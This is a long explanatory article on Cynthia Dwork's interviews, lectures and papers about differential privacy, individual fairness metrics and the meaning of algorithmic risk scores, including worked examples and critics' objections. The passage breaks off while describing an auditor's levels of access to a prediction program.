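# Cynthia Dwork's interviews and talks on algorithmic bias and trustworthy AI

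## Differential privacy and why Dwork starts from definitions

Cynthia Dwork (born 1958) is an American computer scientist who co-invented differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for people whose data go into published statistics, and helped found the mathematical study of fairness in algorithms. According to Japan Prize's *Prof. Cynthia Dwork*, she earned her doctorate at Cornell in 1983, worked at IBM's Almaden laboratory from 1985 to 2000 and at Microsoft Research from 2001 to 2023, and has been Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard since 2017. She and three co-authors won the 2017 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science, for the paper that introduced differential privacy. She received the US National Medal of Science in January 2025 and, in April 2026, the Japan Prize for research toward "an ethical digital society, including differential privacy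 and fairness".

In her interviews, lectures and essays, Dwork repeatedly insists that anyone who calls an algorithm private, fair or accurate should first define the word precisely enough for somebody else to check the claim. She had worked for years among cryptographers, who were used to this requirement, unlike most people who published statistics. She first applied it successfully to privacy.

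### A problem that good security does not solve

Dwork came to the subject through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who was asking what privacy in public could mean once surveillance cameras were everywhere. Dwork told Julia Angwin, then editor-in-chief of the news outlet The Markup, in mid-May 2021 that she had looked for a part of Nissenbaum's question that mathematics could help with. She settled on how an organization can publish statistics about a population while provably protecting everybody in it.

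In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork assumes encryption and honest staff and shows that the privacy problem remains. She used herself as an example in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Center in September 2010, which Zuckerman (2010) recounts in *Cynthia Dwork defines Differential Privacy*. She imagined someone querying a medical database about female distinguished scientists at Microsoft with very curly hair, a group whose only member is Dwork. If the database refuses questions about small groups, an attacker can ask how many Microsoft employees carry the sickle cell trait, and how many employees *other than* curly-haired female distinguished scientists carry it. Both groups are large, but the difference between the two answers reveals whether Dwork carries the trait.

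The obvious fixes fail. If the database adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat the question and average the noise away. The database cannot reliably detect repeats, because a rich query language allows endless ways to phrase the same question, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two phrasings are equivalent. Refusing suspicious questions does not solve the problem either, because a refusal can itself reveal information.

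The most damaging result came from the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim (2003). *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* modeled a database as a string of secret bits, one per person, such as 1 for HIV-positive and 0 for HIV-negative. A query counts the 1s in a chosen set of people, and the database may add an error of at most E to each answer. The attacker queries every possible set and then searches for a string of bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true string fits. Any string that fits is wrong about at most 4E people.

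The proof starts with the people whose true bit is 0. The true count for that group is 0, so the database's answer is at most E. The count from the attacker's string must also be within E of that answer, so the string has at most 2E ones in the group, each of which is a mistake. The same argument gives at most 2E mistakes among the people whose true bit is 1, for a total of at most 4E. With 1,000 people and answers off by as much as 50, the attacker still gets at least 800 people right.

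Asking about every set takes 2^n questions for n people, which is impractical for all but very small databases. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains a second, practical version of the attack. It needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, with an efficient optimization method to do the searching, provided the noise is well below the square root of n. The square root of n is also about the size of ordinary sampling error, the chance variation that comes from surveying some people and not others. For 10,000 people it is on the order of 100. Statisticians would like any noise added for privacy to be much smaller than the sampling error, but at that level an attacker with enough questions can rebuild almost the whole database. Dwork often summarizes this by saying that "overly accurate" estimates of "too many"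 statistics completely destroy privacy, for instance in the abstract of her public lecture *Differential Privacy and the US Census* (2022).

### Looking for the right goal

Dwork told Angwin that Dinur and Nissim thought they had put an end to private data analysis. She focused on the words "too many". At Microsoft she had been thinking about the user database of Hotmail, the company's email service, which held about 500 million people. Anyone who tried to ask it 500 million questions would be thrown off the system first. When Nissim came to visit, she asked him what would happen if they cut the questioning off early. The answer was that noise smaller than the sampling error can be enough to protect privacy if the number of questions stays well below the number of people.

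Dinur and Nissim had described an extreme failure of privacy, and a system can avoid that failure while still protecting people poorly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that discards a random half of its records and answers queries from the rest. It will defeat an attacker trying to recover three quarters of the secrets, but it may reveal everything about the people whose records it kept.

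Dwork and Naor (2010) wrote in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that "a rigorous treatment of privacy requires definitions". They said a definition has to settle what counts as a failure, how powerful the attacker is, and what the attacker already knows from elsewhere. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed a definition under which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork thought this felt right, but it is unachievable, and she explains why with a parable. Suppose Alan Turing's height is a secret, and an attacker knows only that he is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker can then work out his height from a database of average heights.

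Dwork and Naor turned the parable into a theorem. For any database that teaches its users something new, there is a piece of side information that is harmless alone but causes a breach when combined with the published statistics. Roughly, the side information is the secret, scrambled with a key that can be derived from the statistics, so anyone who reads the statistics can unscramble it. The theorem rules out the promise that a useful database will never help anyone learn a secret. It doesn't show that breaches of this kind are common, and Dwork and Naor concede that such an attacker is "arguably contrived".

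In the Berkman talk, Dwork listed cases in which ordinary side information had already done harm. In one, a graduate student identified the "anonymized" medical record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching zip code, birth date and sex against the voter roll. According to Zuckerman's account, these were failures of definition as well as privacy, because the people who released the data used notions of privacy that ignored other databases.

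In the parable, staying out of the database would not have protected Turing. So Dwork and her colleagues gave up on the absolute promise and made a relative one, about the difference that joining the database makes.

### The definition

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published it in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They called the property "indistinguishability"; a colleague, Michael Schroeder, suggested the name that stuck. In words, an analysis is differentially private if it gives nearly the same results whether or not any one person's data is included. In symbols, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible results,

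Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the procedure that produces the published result, and it has to involve some randomness. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means more privacy. D and D′ are interchangeable, so the bound works in both directions. With ε = 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance of appearing without your data has at most about an 11% chance with it. The bound applies to any result, including one that would lead an insurer to turn you down.

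The probabilities in the formula come only from the procedure's own random choices, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what an attacker knows now or may find out later. Dwork calls this being future-proof. The formula also bounds the ratio of the probabilities rather than their difference. A bound on the difference could allow an agency to publish the full records of a few people drawn by lot, because each person's risk is tiny. Under the ratio bound, this scheme fails for every ε, because your record has some chance of appearing if you are in the data and none if you are not, which makes the ratio infinite. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of the paper, call such a "lottery" unpalatable because it sacrifices a few people each time.

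### A coin flip, worked through

Randomized response, the simplest procedure that meets the definition of differential privacy, predates it. Social scientists have used it since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip.

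Someone whose true answer is yes will report yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone whose true answer is no will report yes with probability 1/4, when the first coin shows tails and the second picks yes, so a single yes doesn't prove that the true answer is yes. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for a reported no is also 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The researcher can still recover the total. If p is the true share of people who would say yes, the expected share of reported yeses is

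r = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

and therefore p = 2r − 1/2. If 40% report yes, the estimate is 30%.

The coin flips make the count less accurate. With 10,000 respondents, they alone give the estimate a standard deviation of about 87 people. A trusted organization that holds the true answers can produce a much more accurate count at the same ε. It counts the yeses exactly and adds one random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε with each whole step away from it. Adding or removing one person moves the count by at most 1, so any published figure becomes at most e^ε times more or less likely, as the definition requires. The standard deviation is now √2/ε, or about 1.3 people, however many took part. But the respondents have to trust whoever holds the data.

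At ε = 0.1 the same noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That is negligible in a count of 10,000 but large in a count of 20, so the noise distorts counts of small groups most. Dwork told Angwin that she and her colleagues felt very strongly about protecting outliers, who often need protection most. But Zuckerman noted in 2010 that techniques that hide outliers also make them hard to study.

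### Smoking and X-rays

Dwork often uses two illustrations when she explains this to a general audience. One shows the limit of the guarantee. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a known smoker's insurance premiums go up. The study has harmed the smoker, but it would have harmed them just as much if they hadn't taken part, because the finding doesn't depend on any one participant. Differential privacy covers only the harm that comes from taking part in a study, not the harm that comes from what the study teaches about everybody. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a joint statement from June 2021 that lists Dwork as its contact, calls the smoker "Mr. S" and argues more bluntly that to count the inference about his cancer risk as a violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

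That is a persuasive reason for drawing the line there. If learning that smoking is dangerous counted as a breach, medical research could not go on. But this is no comfort to the smoker, and it leaves open whether insurers should be free to use the finding. Dwork has not claimed otherwise. In the 2010 talk she pointed out that the same finding might send the smoker to a program for quitting, and the discussion turned to who gets to weigh such harms against such benefits, a question that mathematics can't settle.

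Dwork's other illustration shows how privacy loss accumulates. In the Bernard Lecture at Davidson College in North Carolina on 23 April 2026, she compared each published statistic to "a small X-ray", according to the college's *Privacy Pioneer Cynthia Dwork Delivers Bernard Lecture on Data Protection* (2026). One exposure does little damage, but many together can destroy privacy completely. She had given Angwin a fuller version five years earlier, in which a more accurate statistic is a higher dose, and a doctor who orders another image has to ask whether it is worth adding to the total.

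If one analysis has privacy loss ε₁ and another ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. In the coin-flip example, suppose a survey asks two sensitive questions, with separate coins for each. A person whose true answers are both yes reports two yeses with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and a person whose true answers are both no does so with probability 1/16. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, compared with 3 for a single question, so ε doubles from ln 3 to ln 9. The rule also holds across institutions that don't coordinate, such as two hospitals with some of the same patients. Many other attempts to define privacy have no such rule, so two releases that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

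Ten statistics at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1, which allows a result to become 2.7 times as likely. A hundred have a total of 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000, so the basic guarantee provides almost no assurance of privacy. An organization that wants to publish more statistics has to set a total ε in advance and add more noise to each one.

### What she leaves to others

Lipton (2015), in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, called differential privacy "one of the greatest definitions of this century", while acknowledging that the century was only fifteen years old. The word "definition" is accurate because, as Dwork stressed to Angwin, differential privacy is not a specific algorithm, and different algorithms can satisfy it with very different losses of accuracy. Apple, Google and Microsoft have built it into their products, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020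 census. However, the Commerce Department moved against such methods in a directive of 4 June 2026, which Dwork (2026) discussed in a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

Differential privacy states its goal, lets people prove that a given procedure meets it, quantifies the privacy loss, and makes clear which harms it doesn't cover. Readers who had followed Dwork's work on it had reason to ask the same of her next definition. Dwork wrote in *A Firm Foundation* that the selection of ε, which bounds the privacy loss, "is a social question", and in 2010 she and her colleagues were still trying to work out a reasonable value.

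By then, Dwork had also encountered a harm that differential privacy does not prevent. Toward the end of the Berkman talk, she asked whether advertisers should be able to target people by race, and what to make of a credit company that chooses its offers based on a customer's browsing history, if that history encodes race. A company could learn the link between browsing history and race from differentially private statistics, which protect each individual's data, and then use it.

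## Fairness as treating similar people similarly, 2012 to 2017

The credit company that Dwork asked about at the Berkman Center resembles Capital One, which the Wall Street Journal had described a month earlier, in August 2010. Capital One was using a tracking network to decide which credit card to show first-time visitors to its website. The network used people's browsing, shopping and location to sort them into 66 categories, such as "White Picket Fences" for families with a median income of just over $50,000. Julia Angwin, one of the article's two reporters, later interviewed Dwork for The Markup.

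The article raised the fear of steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers toward worse credit. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) used the case as its motivating example and proposed a definition of fairness that could be used to test a company's choices. The paper, formally published in 2012, began Dwork's research on the subject.

### Why ignoring group membership fails

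A company can try to be fair by deleting race or sex from its data. Dwork and colleagues call this "fairness through blindness" and point out that the remaining data often contain the same information. For example, deleting the "interested in men/women" field from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted it from the preferences of his male friends.

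Blindness can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Dwork's favorite example has two cultures that steer their bright students toward different subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a college has 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, and that 20% of each group are bright. The 180 bright majority students all study finance, the 20 bright minority students all study math, and the rest study neither. If the college selects the finance students, it rejects all 20 bright minority students. The rule would still look excellent to anyone who checked only its accuracy, because it makes the right decision about 980 of the 1,000 applicants, or 98%.

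With these numbers, the college could fix its rule without knowing anyone's group by also admitting the math students. That fix fails in the paper's version, because each culture also steers its weaker students toward the other subject. Suppose the other 720 majority students study math and the other 80 minority students study finance. Admitting students from both subjects now means admitting everyone. The best rule based on subject alone is still to admit the finance students, but its accuracy drops to 90%, because it rejects all 20 bright minority students and admits the 80 weaker ones. A college that knows the groups can admit finance students from the majority and math students from the minority, and make no mistakes. Hiding group membership therefore makes admissions both less fair and less accurate. Dwork later explained that the "awareness" in the paper's title means cross-cultural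 awareness.

### A limit on how differently two people can fare

The definition starts from a similarity metric, written d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two people x and y for a particular task. A distance of 0 means that they are alike for that task, and 1 means that they are very different. The algorithm M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of rejection. M is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

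D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the simplest version, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If one applicant has a 70% chance of approval and another has 60%, D is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With only two outcomes, D is the difference in the chance of approval. If d(x, y) = 0.1 and the first applicant has a 70% chance, the second must have between 60% and 80%.

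Under this definition, hard cutoffs are usually unfair. A bank that approves applicants with credit scores of at least 650 and rejects everyone else treats applicants at 649 and 650 in opposite ways, so D = 1. If the metric puts them 0.01 apart, the bank violates the definition. To comply, it has to raise the chance of approval gradually as scores rise, so applicants in the middle face a kind of lottery. They may dislike the randomness, but a sharp line between 649 and 650 is hardly less arbitrary.

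A bank could also comply by treating everybody identically, for instance by rejecting them all. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the company state how much it would lose from each outcome for each person. A computer then finds the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that respect the limit for every pair. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Companies can pursue their own interests within the limits, so two can use the same metric even if one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit. Dwork and colleagues are skeptical of the company, however, and give the job of classifying people to whoever holds the data.

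This is a close relative of differential privacy. If D measures the ratio of probabilities instead of their difference, the fairness condition becomes

Pr[M(x) = a] ≤ e^d(x,y) × Pr[M(y) = a]

for every outcome a. To recover differential privacy, let x and y be whole datasets instead of people, and let the distance be ε times the number of records in which they differ. Both definitions limit how much the result may change when the input changes a little. But in privacy the definition itself settles what counts as a little, namely one person's data. For fairness, somebody has to decide, for each task, how far apart any two people are.

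### When acceptance rates come out equal

Dwork and colleagues consider equal acceptance rates across groups insufficient on their own to make an algorithm fair. The paper calls such equality statistical parity, a form of group fairness. In the harsher college example, the college could admit the 180 bright majority students and 20 of the 80 weaker minority students who study finance. It would then accept exactly 20% of each group but no bright minority students. A malicious company could do this on purpose, choosing unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring more people from that group. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky told Dwork and colleagues of a milder variant, in which firms that face audits interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

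Individual fairness sometimes produces equal acceptance rates between groups anyway. The earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance, measured by the metric, that members of one group would have to move to be distributed like the other. The paper proves that, for a metric that obeys the usual rules of distance and never exceeds 1, this distance equals the largest gap in acceptance rates that an individually fair algorithm can produce.

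Treating similar people similarly permits very unequal results when two groups differ a lot under the metric. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of another have high test scores, and that the metric puts high and low scorers at a distance of 1. Half of the first group would have to move that distance to match the second, so the earthmover distance, which limits the gap in acceptance rates, is 0.5. A college that admits all the high scorers and no one else reaches this limit, with acceptance rates of 80% and 30%. If high and low scorers were at a distance of 0.2 instead, the gap could be at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

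The paper shows how a hostile lender could exploit this. Suppose 90 of 100 minority members and 90 of 900 majority members have low credit scores. The lender shows people with high scores an attractive loan and people with low scores an insulting advertisement that drives them away. Similar people get similar treatment, yet the lender has got rid of 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

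For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action." The algorithm must produce equal rates while still treating similar people similarly within each group, and it departs from the metric across groups as little as it can. Alternatively, society can adjust the metric so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The argument for this is that the original metric may miss potential that people had no chance to develop.

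### Who decides who is similar

The paper assumes that somebody can supply the metric, and it describes justifying this assumption as one of its most challenging aspects. Ideally the metric captures the truth about who is similar. Otherwise it is the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", and is public and open to continual revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organization might propose it.

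In a 2016 interview with *Quanta Magazine*, "How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair," Dwork called fairness a much harder problem than privacy and said, "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom." She imagined an admissions officer comparing two students who are nothing like each other but might be equally desirable, and said she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning. The measure of similarity also has to change with the task. An advertiser may reasonably distinguish between two people when selling hair products, but the same distinction would be illegal when selling loans.

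Dwork found one proposal moving. John Roemer, an expert on distributive justice at Yale, suggested grouping students by their mother's level of education, ranking each group by hours of homework per week, and taking the top students from each. A student from a home with little education may never have seen anybody study for long hours, so it may not occur to her that she could. Dwork recognized this from her own childhood. She had dutifully practiced the piano for half an hour a day until, early in high school, she heard another student play a Beethoven sonata. After that she practiced for about four hours a day. She compared fair affirmative action to the Texas policy that guarantees the top students at each high school a place at any state university. Because the schools are segregated, the policy reaches the top performers in each group.

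Roemer's proposal amounts to a metric that treats the hardest-working students in each group as similar, however many hours they work. But somebody still has to choose the groups. A college that used family income instead of the mother's education would admit different students, and mathematics can't determine which choice is right. Dwork's answer was "sunshine". She expected the first metrics to be wrong, and wanted organizations to publish them so that people could argue about them and influence how they change.

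Critics have focused on the same weakness. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity an "essentially contested construct", meaning people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it, and says papers on individual fairness often play this down. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "as agreed upon by society", but much less so of what Dwork told Quanta Magazine. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a metric had prevented the definition's use in practice, and proposed approximating one by questioning a human arbiter with expert knowledge and no explicit biases. Finding such an arbiter may be no easier than finding the metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) requires less from experts, on the premise that they can hardly say how similar two people are but can more easily judge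 whether the two are equally deserving.

Recent evidence suggests that people agree only somewhat, even on these simpler questions. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) reports a study in which ten people judged 500 pairs of Black criminal defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white ones, without seeing race on the profiles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.55 and 0.51. In a second study, 60 people judged whether given differences in risk score were acceptable for similar defendants, and agreement fell to about 0.4. These levels may be enough to start a public argument about a metric, but they fall well short of consensus. The studies also left out the hardest comparisons, those between Black and white defendants. Dwork and colleagues had predicted that comparisons between groups would most need human insight.

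### Explanations and secret algorithms

An algorithm might not have to be public if the metric is public. Dwork discussed this question at a Harvard Law School panel on the use of AI in the justice system on 10 October 2017 (Berkman Klein Center, 2017). The fullest record is the live-blog *Algorithmic fairness*, in which David Weinberger paraphrases the speakers and warns that he will get things wrong, so the remarks below follow his wording, not Dwork's.

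Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist on the panel, wanted every system to be able to explain its conclusion on something like an index card. Dwork was not a big fan of insisting on explanations. She gave the example of a list of rules for spotting poisonous mushrooms by stalk and smell. The list looks simple, but if each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, the full reason for one verdict can be very complicated. Seltzer replied that a rejected loan applicant could at least learn of one factor to work on. Dwork agreed, but said that asking how to get a different result is very different from asking why you got this one. The Harvard Gazette's *When machines rule, should humans object?* (2017) also reports her saying that decision processes can be too complex to explain easily.

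Dwork had long had reason to distrust explanations. The 2012 paper describes "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one obviously better-qualified white applicant so that it can point to that person whenever anybody complains of being rejected because of race. An explanation of a single decision can be true and still conceal a pattern that only shows up when somebody compares many people.

When the moderator asked about companies that keep their algorithms secret, Dwork pointed to cryptography, according to Weinberger. Cryptographers can prove that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret, and a company could use the same technique to prove something about its algorithm. Seltzer asked whether anybody would take a pill without knowing how it worked. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain said people do so all the time, and Dwork added that they are relying on testing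 rather than transparency.

This fits her demand for definitions, because a company can only prove a property that somebody has written down. A company could prove that its secret algorithm respects every limit set by a published metric, but without such a metric it could prove only some other property, which the public might mistake for fairness. Dwork conceded that secrecy was not the only problem, and Zittrain asked why a city should buy secret software for its courts at all. He also thought that her work might be better for revealing what is unfair than for establishing what is fair.

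### Handing morality to experts

In 2015 the New York Times published an interview with Dwork on algorithms and bias. This account relies on an independent blog post about the interview at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. The interviewer asked who is responsible for making sure that software doesn't discriminate, and Dwork said that an ethicist could answer better. She said her own goal was to find a mathematically rigorous definition of fairness and algorithms that guarantee it, and that she had only begun.

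The post accuses her of evading philosophy three times, by looking for a technical solution, referring what is left to an academic specialist, and letting a regulator or a civil rights organization set the terms of fairness. It objects that each step replaces the moral judgment of ordinary people with that of an expert.

The last part of the charge selectively quotes the paper on regulators and civil rights organizations, leaving out the sentence just before, which says that the metric should be public and open to discussion. The post also mentions that the paper cites the philosopher John Rawls, as if to add another expert, but the paper cites him for the tradition of making such standards public. Two years before the Times interview, Dwork and Mulligan had written in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (2013) that debates about big data are "about values first, and about math and machines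 only second". They wanted the definition of who must be treated similarly to be kept outside the system, where policymakers and others could influence it. They then wanted to run test cases through the system to check that it complied.

The objection still has some force, because a right to argue about a metric doesn't include a right to decide it. Few people could follow a dispute about distances computed from dozens of attributes, and the paper raises the possibility of asking a panel of experts to supply the distances. A mathematical guarantee might also discourage people from arguing at all. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes a university course, observes that a judge may question a witness but is highly unlikely to question a computer. Dwork's proposal answers the critics only if an institution has to listen to complaints and can change the metric in response,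 and she did not say which institution that should be.

### What a system does in use

Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, has a different complaint. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about his book *Algorithmic Realism*, he argues that accuracy scores and fairness metrics matter less than what a system does once people use it. His argument applies to Dwork's metric too, although hers is a rule about people and the metrics he means are measurements of an algorithm's results, such as acceptance rates. In an earlier paper, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), he accepts that each mathematical definition captures something desirable but denies that any of them captures fairness completely.

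Green came to this view after working on a project in Memphis, Tennessee, to predict which houses the city should repair, buy or demolish. His team struggled to get data on every property. The web platform they built stopped working soon after they handed it over, because the city had no staff to maintain it. The biggest problem was that Memphis couldn't afford to act on the predictions. In his later research, he found that algorithms that score well on accuracy and fairness can fail because the people meant to use them misunderstand the results or don't want them.

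In Shah's example, shrinking every risk score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5 eliminated all observed violations of the limits on score differences. But every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that used 0.5 as its cutoff would make the same decisions as before. The regulator can detect this by applying Dwork's definition to the court's decisions instead of the scores, because the cutoff still gives very similar people opposite outcomes.

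Green's point is strongest when a judge uses more than the algorithm's output. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness survives any later step that uses only that output. The proof therefore doesn't cover a judge who also meets the defendant, reads the file and can ignore the recommendation. A regulator could apply the metric to the judge's final decisions, because M can stand for any procedure that turns people into outcomes. But each defendant gets only one decision, so the regulator would have to estimate the underlying probabilities from many similar cases, and would need the metric to determine which cases are similar.

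A public metric would therefore meet part of Green's objection, if somebody checks it against what finally happens to people. It would have done little for Memphis, because the city would have had no money to repair the houses even if all the residents had accepted a metric for which ones were alike.

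## What a risk score means: the lectures of 2018 to 2024

Dwork's definition of fairness needs a similarity metric, and for some decisions one might seem to exist already. A lender could set the distance between two applicants to the difference in their chances of repaying. Algorithms routinely give each person a risk score between 0 and 1, which most people read as the probability that she will repay a loan, survive a cancer or commit another crime.

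Dwork's lectures gradually moved from asking who is similar to whom to asking what risk scores mean. Her keynote at a Harvard conference on human rights and AI in November 2018 was still about fairness in general, and the abstract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Skewed or Rescued?* (2018) doesn't mention the probability of individual events. By September 2021, when she gave a Turing Lecture, that probability was her whole subject. The lecture's abstract includes the sentence "We cannot even say what a 'probability' is!" and appears in *What are your chances?* (2021), a listing from C2D3, a data science center at the University of Cambridge.

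### Events that happen only once

In a later lecture at Northeastern University in Boston, Dwork gave two reasons why the right similarity metric is so hard to find, according to George in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*. The first was that nobody can send the same student through college repeatedly to see how often she graduates. A coin can be flipped repeatedly, and a 50% chance of heads means that 1,000 flips will very likely produce about 500 heads. The second reason was that the metric would have to come from a fair system, which may not exist.

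An older answer is that a risk score is the frequency of an outcome among similar people. If a hospital records only a patient's age and the shape of her tumor, a 70% chance of survival can mean that 70% of patients with that age and tumor shape survived. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues point out that this works only while the data are coarse. A hospital that records whole genomes, or a lender that records browsing histories, has only one person of each type, so the frequency for each type is either 0 or 1.

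*Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball* (MCML, 2022), the abstract for Dwork's May 2022 lecture in Munich, describes the probability of a non-repeatable event as "the defining problem of AI". Dwork meant "defining" literally, as a problem of definition. At Harvard's Ding Shum lecture in March 2023, she said that risk prediction has "a huge definitional problem", as The Harvard Crimson reported. "We don't even know what it's supposed to be doing," she said of a function that predicts risk. If an algorithm gives an event a probability of three quarters, the event may or may not happen, and neither outcome shows whether the probability was right.

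Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same contrast with older computing tasks in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Anyone can check whether a computer has sorted a list correctly, but there is no agreed definition of a correct prediction. Dwork's phrase does not apply to all AI, since a program that plays chess or proves theorems has a goal that people can state and check. It does fit the systems she was discussing, which score people for loans, medical treatment and bail.

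### Two worlds with the same record

Dwork asked the Ding Shum audience to imagine two worlds, one with real uncertainty about the future and one without. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 people a score of 0.75. In the uncertain world, each person has a 75% chance of the outcome. In the other world, 750 are certain to have it and 250 are certain not to, but nothing in the data shows which group a person belongs to.

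Either way, about 750 people will have the outcome. In the uncertain world the count will vary by chance, typically by about 14, but this variation doesn't help anyone tell the worlds apart. If 743 people have the outcome, the record also fits a world in which exactly those 743 were certain to have it. Rewinding time is impossible, but it would settle the matter, because in the world without uncertainty the same people would have the outcome every time.

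The usual measures of error don't help either. A common one averages the squared gap between each person's score and their outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Here 750 people have a gap of 0.25 and 250 have a gap of 0.75, so the average squared error is 0.1875. Gopalan and Hu explain that this error is the sum of two parts, one from the distance between the scores and the true probabilities and the other from chance. In the uncertain world, all of it comes from chance and no algorithm could do better, while in the other world all of it comes from wrong scores and an algorithm with the right information could reduce it to zero. A hospital that sees only the 0.1875 can't tell whether it should look for better data.

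### Testing scores against simulated outcomes

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. They call a string of digits pseudorandom if no efficient test can distinguish it from a truly random one, even though a simple program produced it. Dwork, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona applied this idea to predictions. They asked whether anybody could distinguish the scores from the true probabilities by looking at the outcomes, rather than whether the two were equal.

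Their definition, outcome indistinguishability, compares real outcomes with simulated ones. To simulate an outcome for a person with a score of 0.75, a computer flips a weighted coin that has a 75% chance of landing on "yes". A test, written A, looks at one randomly chosen person and one outcome, and answers 1 or 0. The algorithm p satisfies the definition if, for every test A in a specified set,

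|Pr[A(i, o\*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here i is the person, o\* is the real outcome and õ is the simulated one. The p inside the brackets stands for whatever access the test has to the algorithm. The number ε is the largest gap the definition allows, and is unrelated to privacy loss. The test must output 1 about equally often for real and simulated outcomes, but a 1 is neither good nor bad in itself.

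Suppose an auditor checks a subgroup of 200 of the 1,000 people. Her test outputs 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup and has the outcome. Since everyone's score is 0.75, the simulation produces about 150 outcomes in the subgroup, so the test outputs 1 with probability 150/1,000, or 0.15. In reality only 100 members of the subgroup have the outcome, so the probability is 0.10. The gap is 0.05, and the algorithm fails for any smaller ε. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because it would typically move the count for 200 people by about 6, not 50.

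An auditor who checks only the whole population would find no error in the same score. If 750 of the 1,000 people have the outcome, the score is calibrated, meaning that 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 have it. But the rate is 50% inside the subgroup and about 81% outside it, where 650 of 800 people have the outcome.

Calibration is still useful. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by not carrying one in the rain. She should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated and she has no other information, the same rule is best even when the forecast isn't the true probability. But a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain is also calibrated, and one whose forecasts are too high for one kind of day and too low for another can also be calibrated.

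In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration, under which the scores have to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the collection can include any group that a computer can identify efficiently, whether defined by race, sex or something else, such as a particular medical history. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability when the tests can use each person's score. Every collection of groups has a closely related set of tests, and vice versa.

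This also gives a method for building the scores. A computer looks for a test that the current scores fail, corrects the scores, and looks again. In the example, it could lower the subgroup's score to 0.5 and raise everyone else's to about 0.81, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to about 0.172. Each such correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody sees those. The scores can only improve so much, so after a limited number of rounds, no test in the set shows a gap large enough to correct.

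### What an auditor needs to see

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes and tries to tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access.

If the board can't see the program's scores, it can check whether the program predicts the right number of survivors in a group. That is enough to expose the score in the example of the 200 people. But suppose another program gives 100 patients in a group a score of 0.9 and the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 75 patients survive in each half. The program correctly predicts 150 survivors in total. If the board's tests can't distinguish the two halves using only the patients' files, the board will find nothing wrong.

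At the next level, sample access, the board sees the score beside each patient's file. It can now pick out the patients with a score of 0.9 and find that only 75% of them survived.

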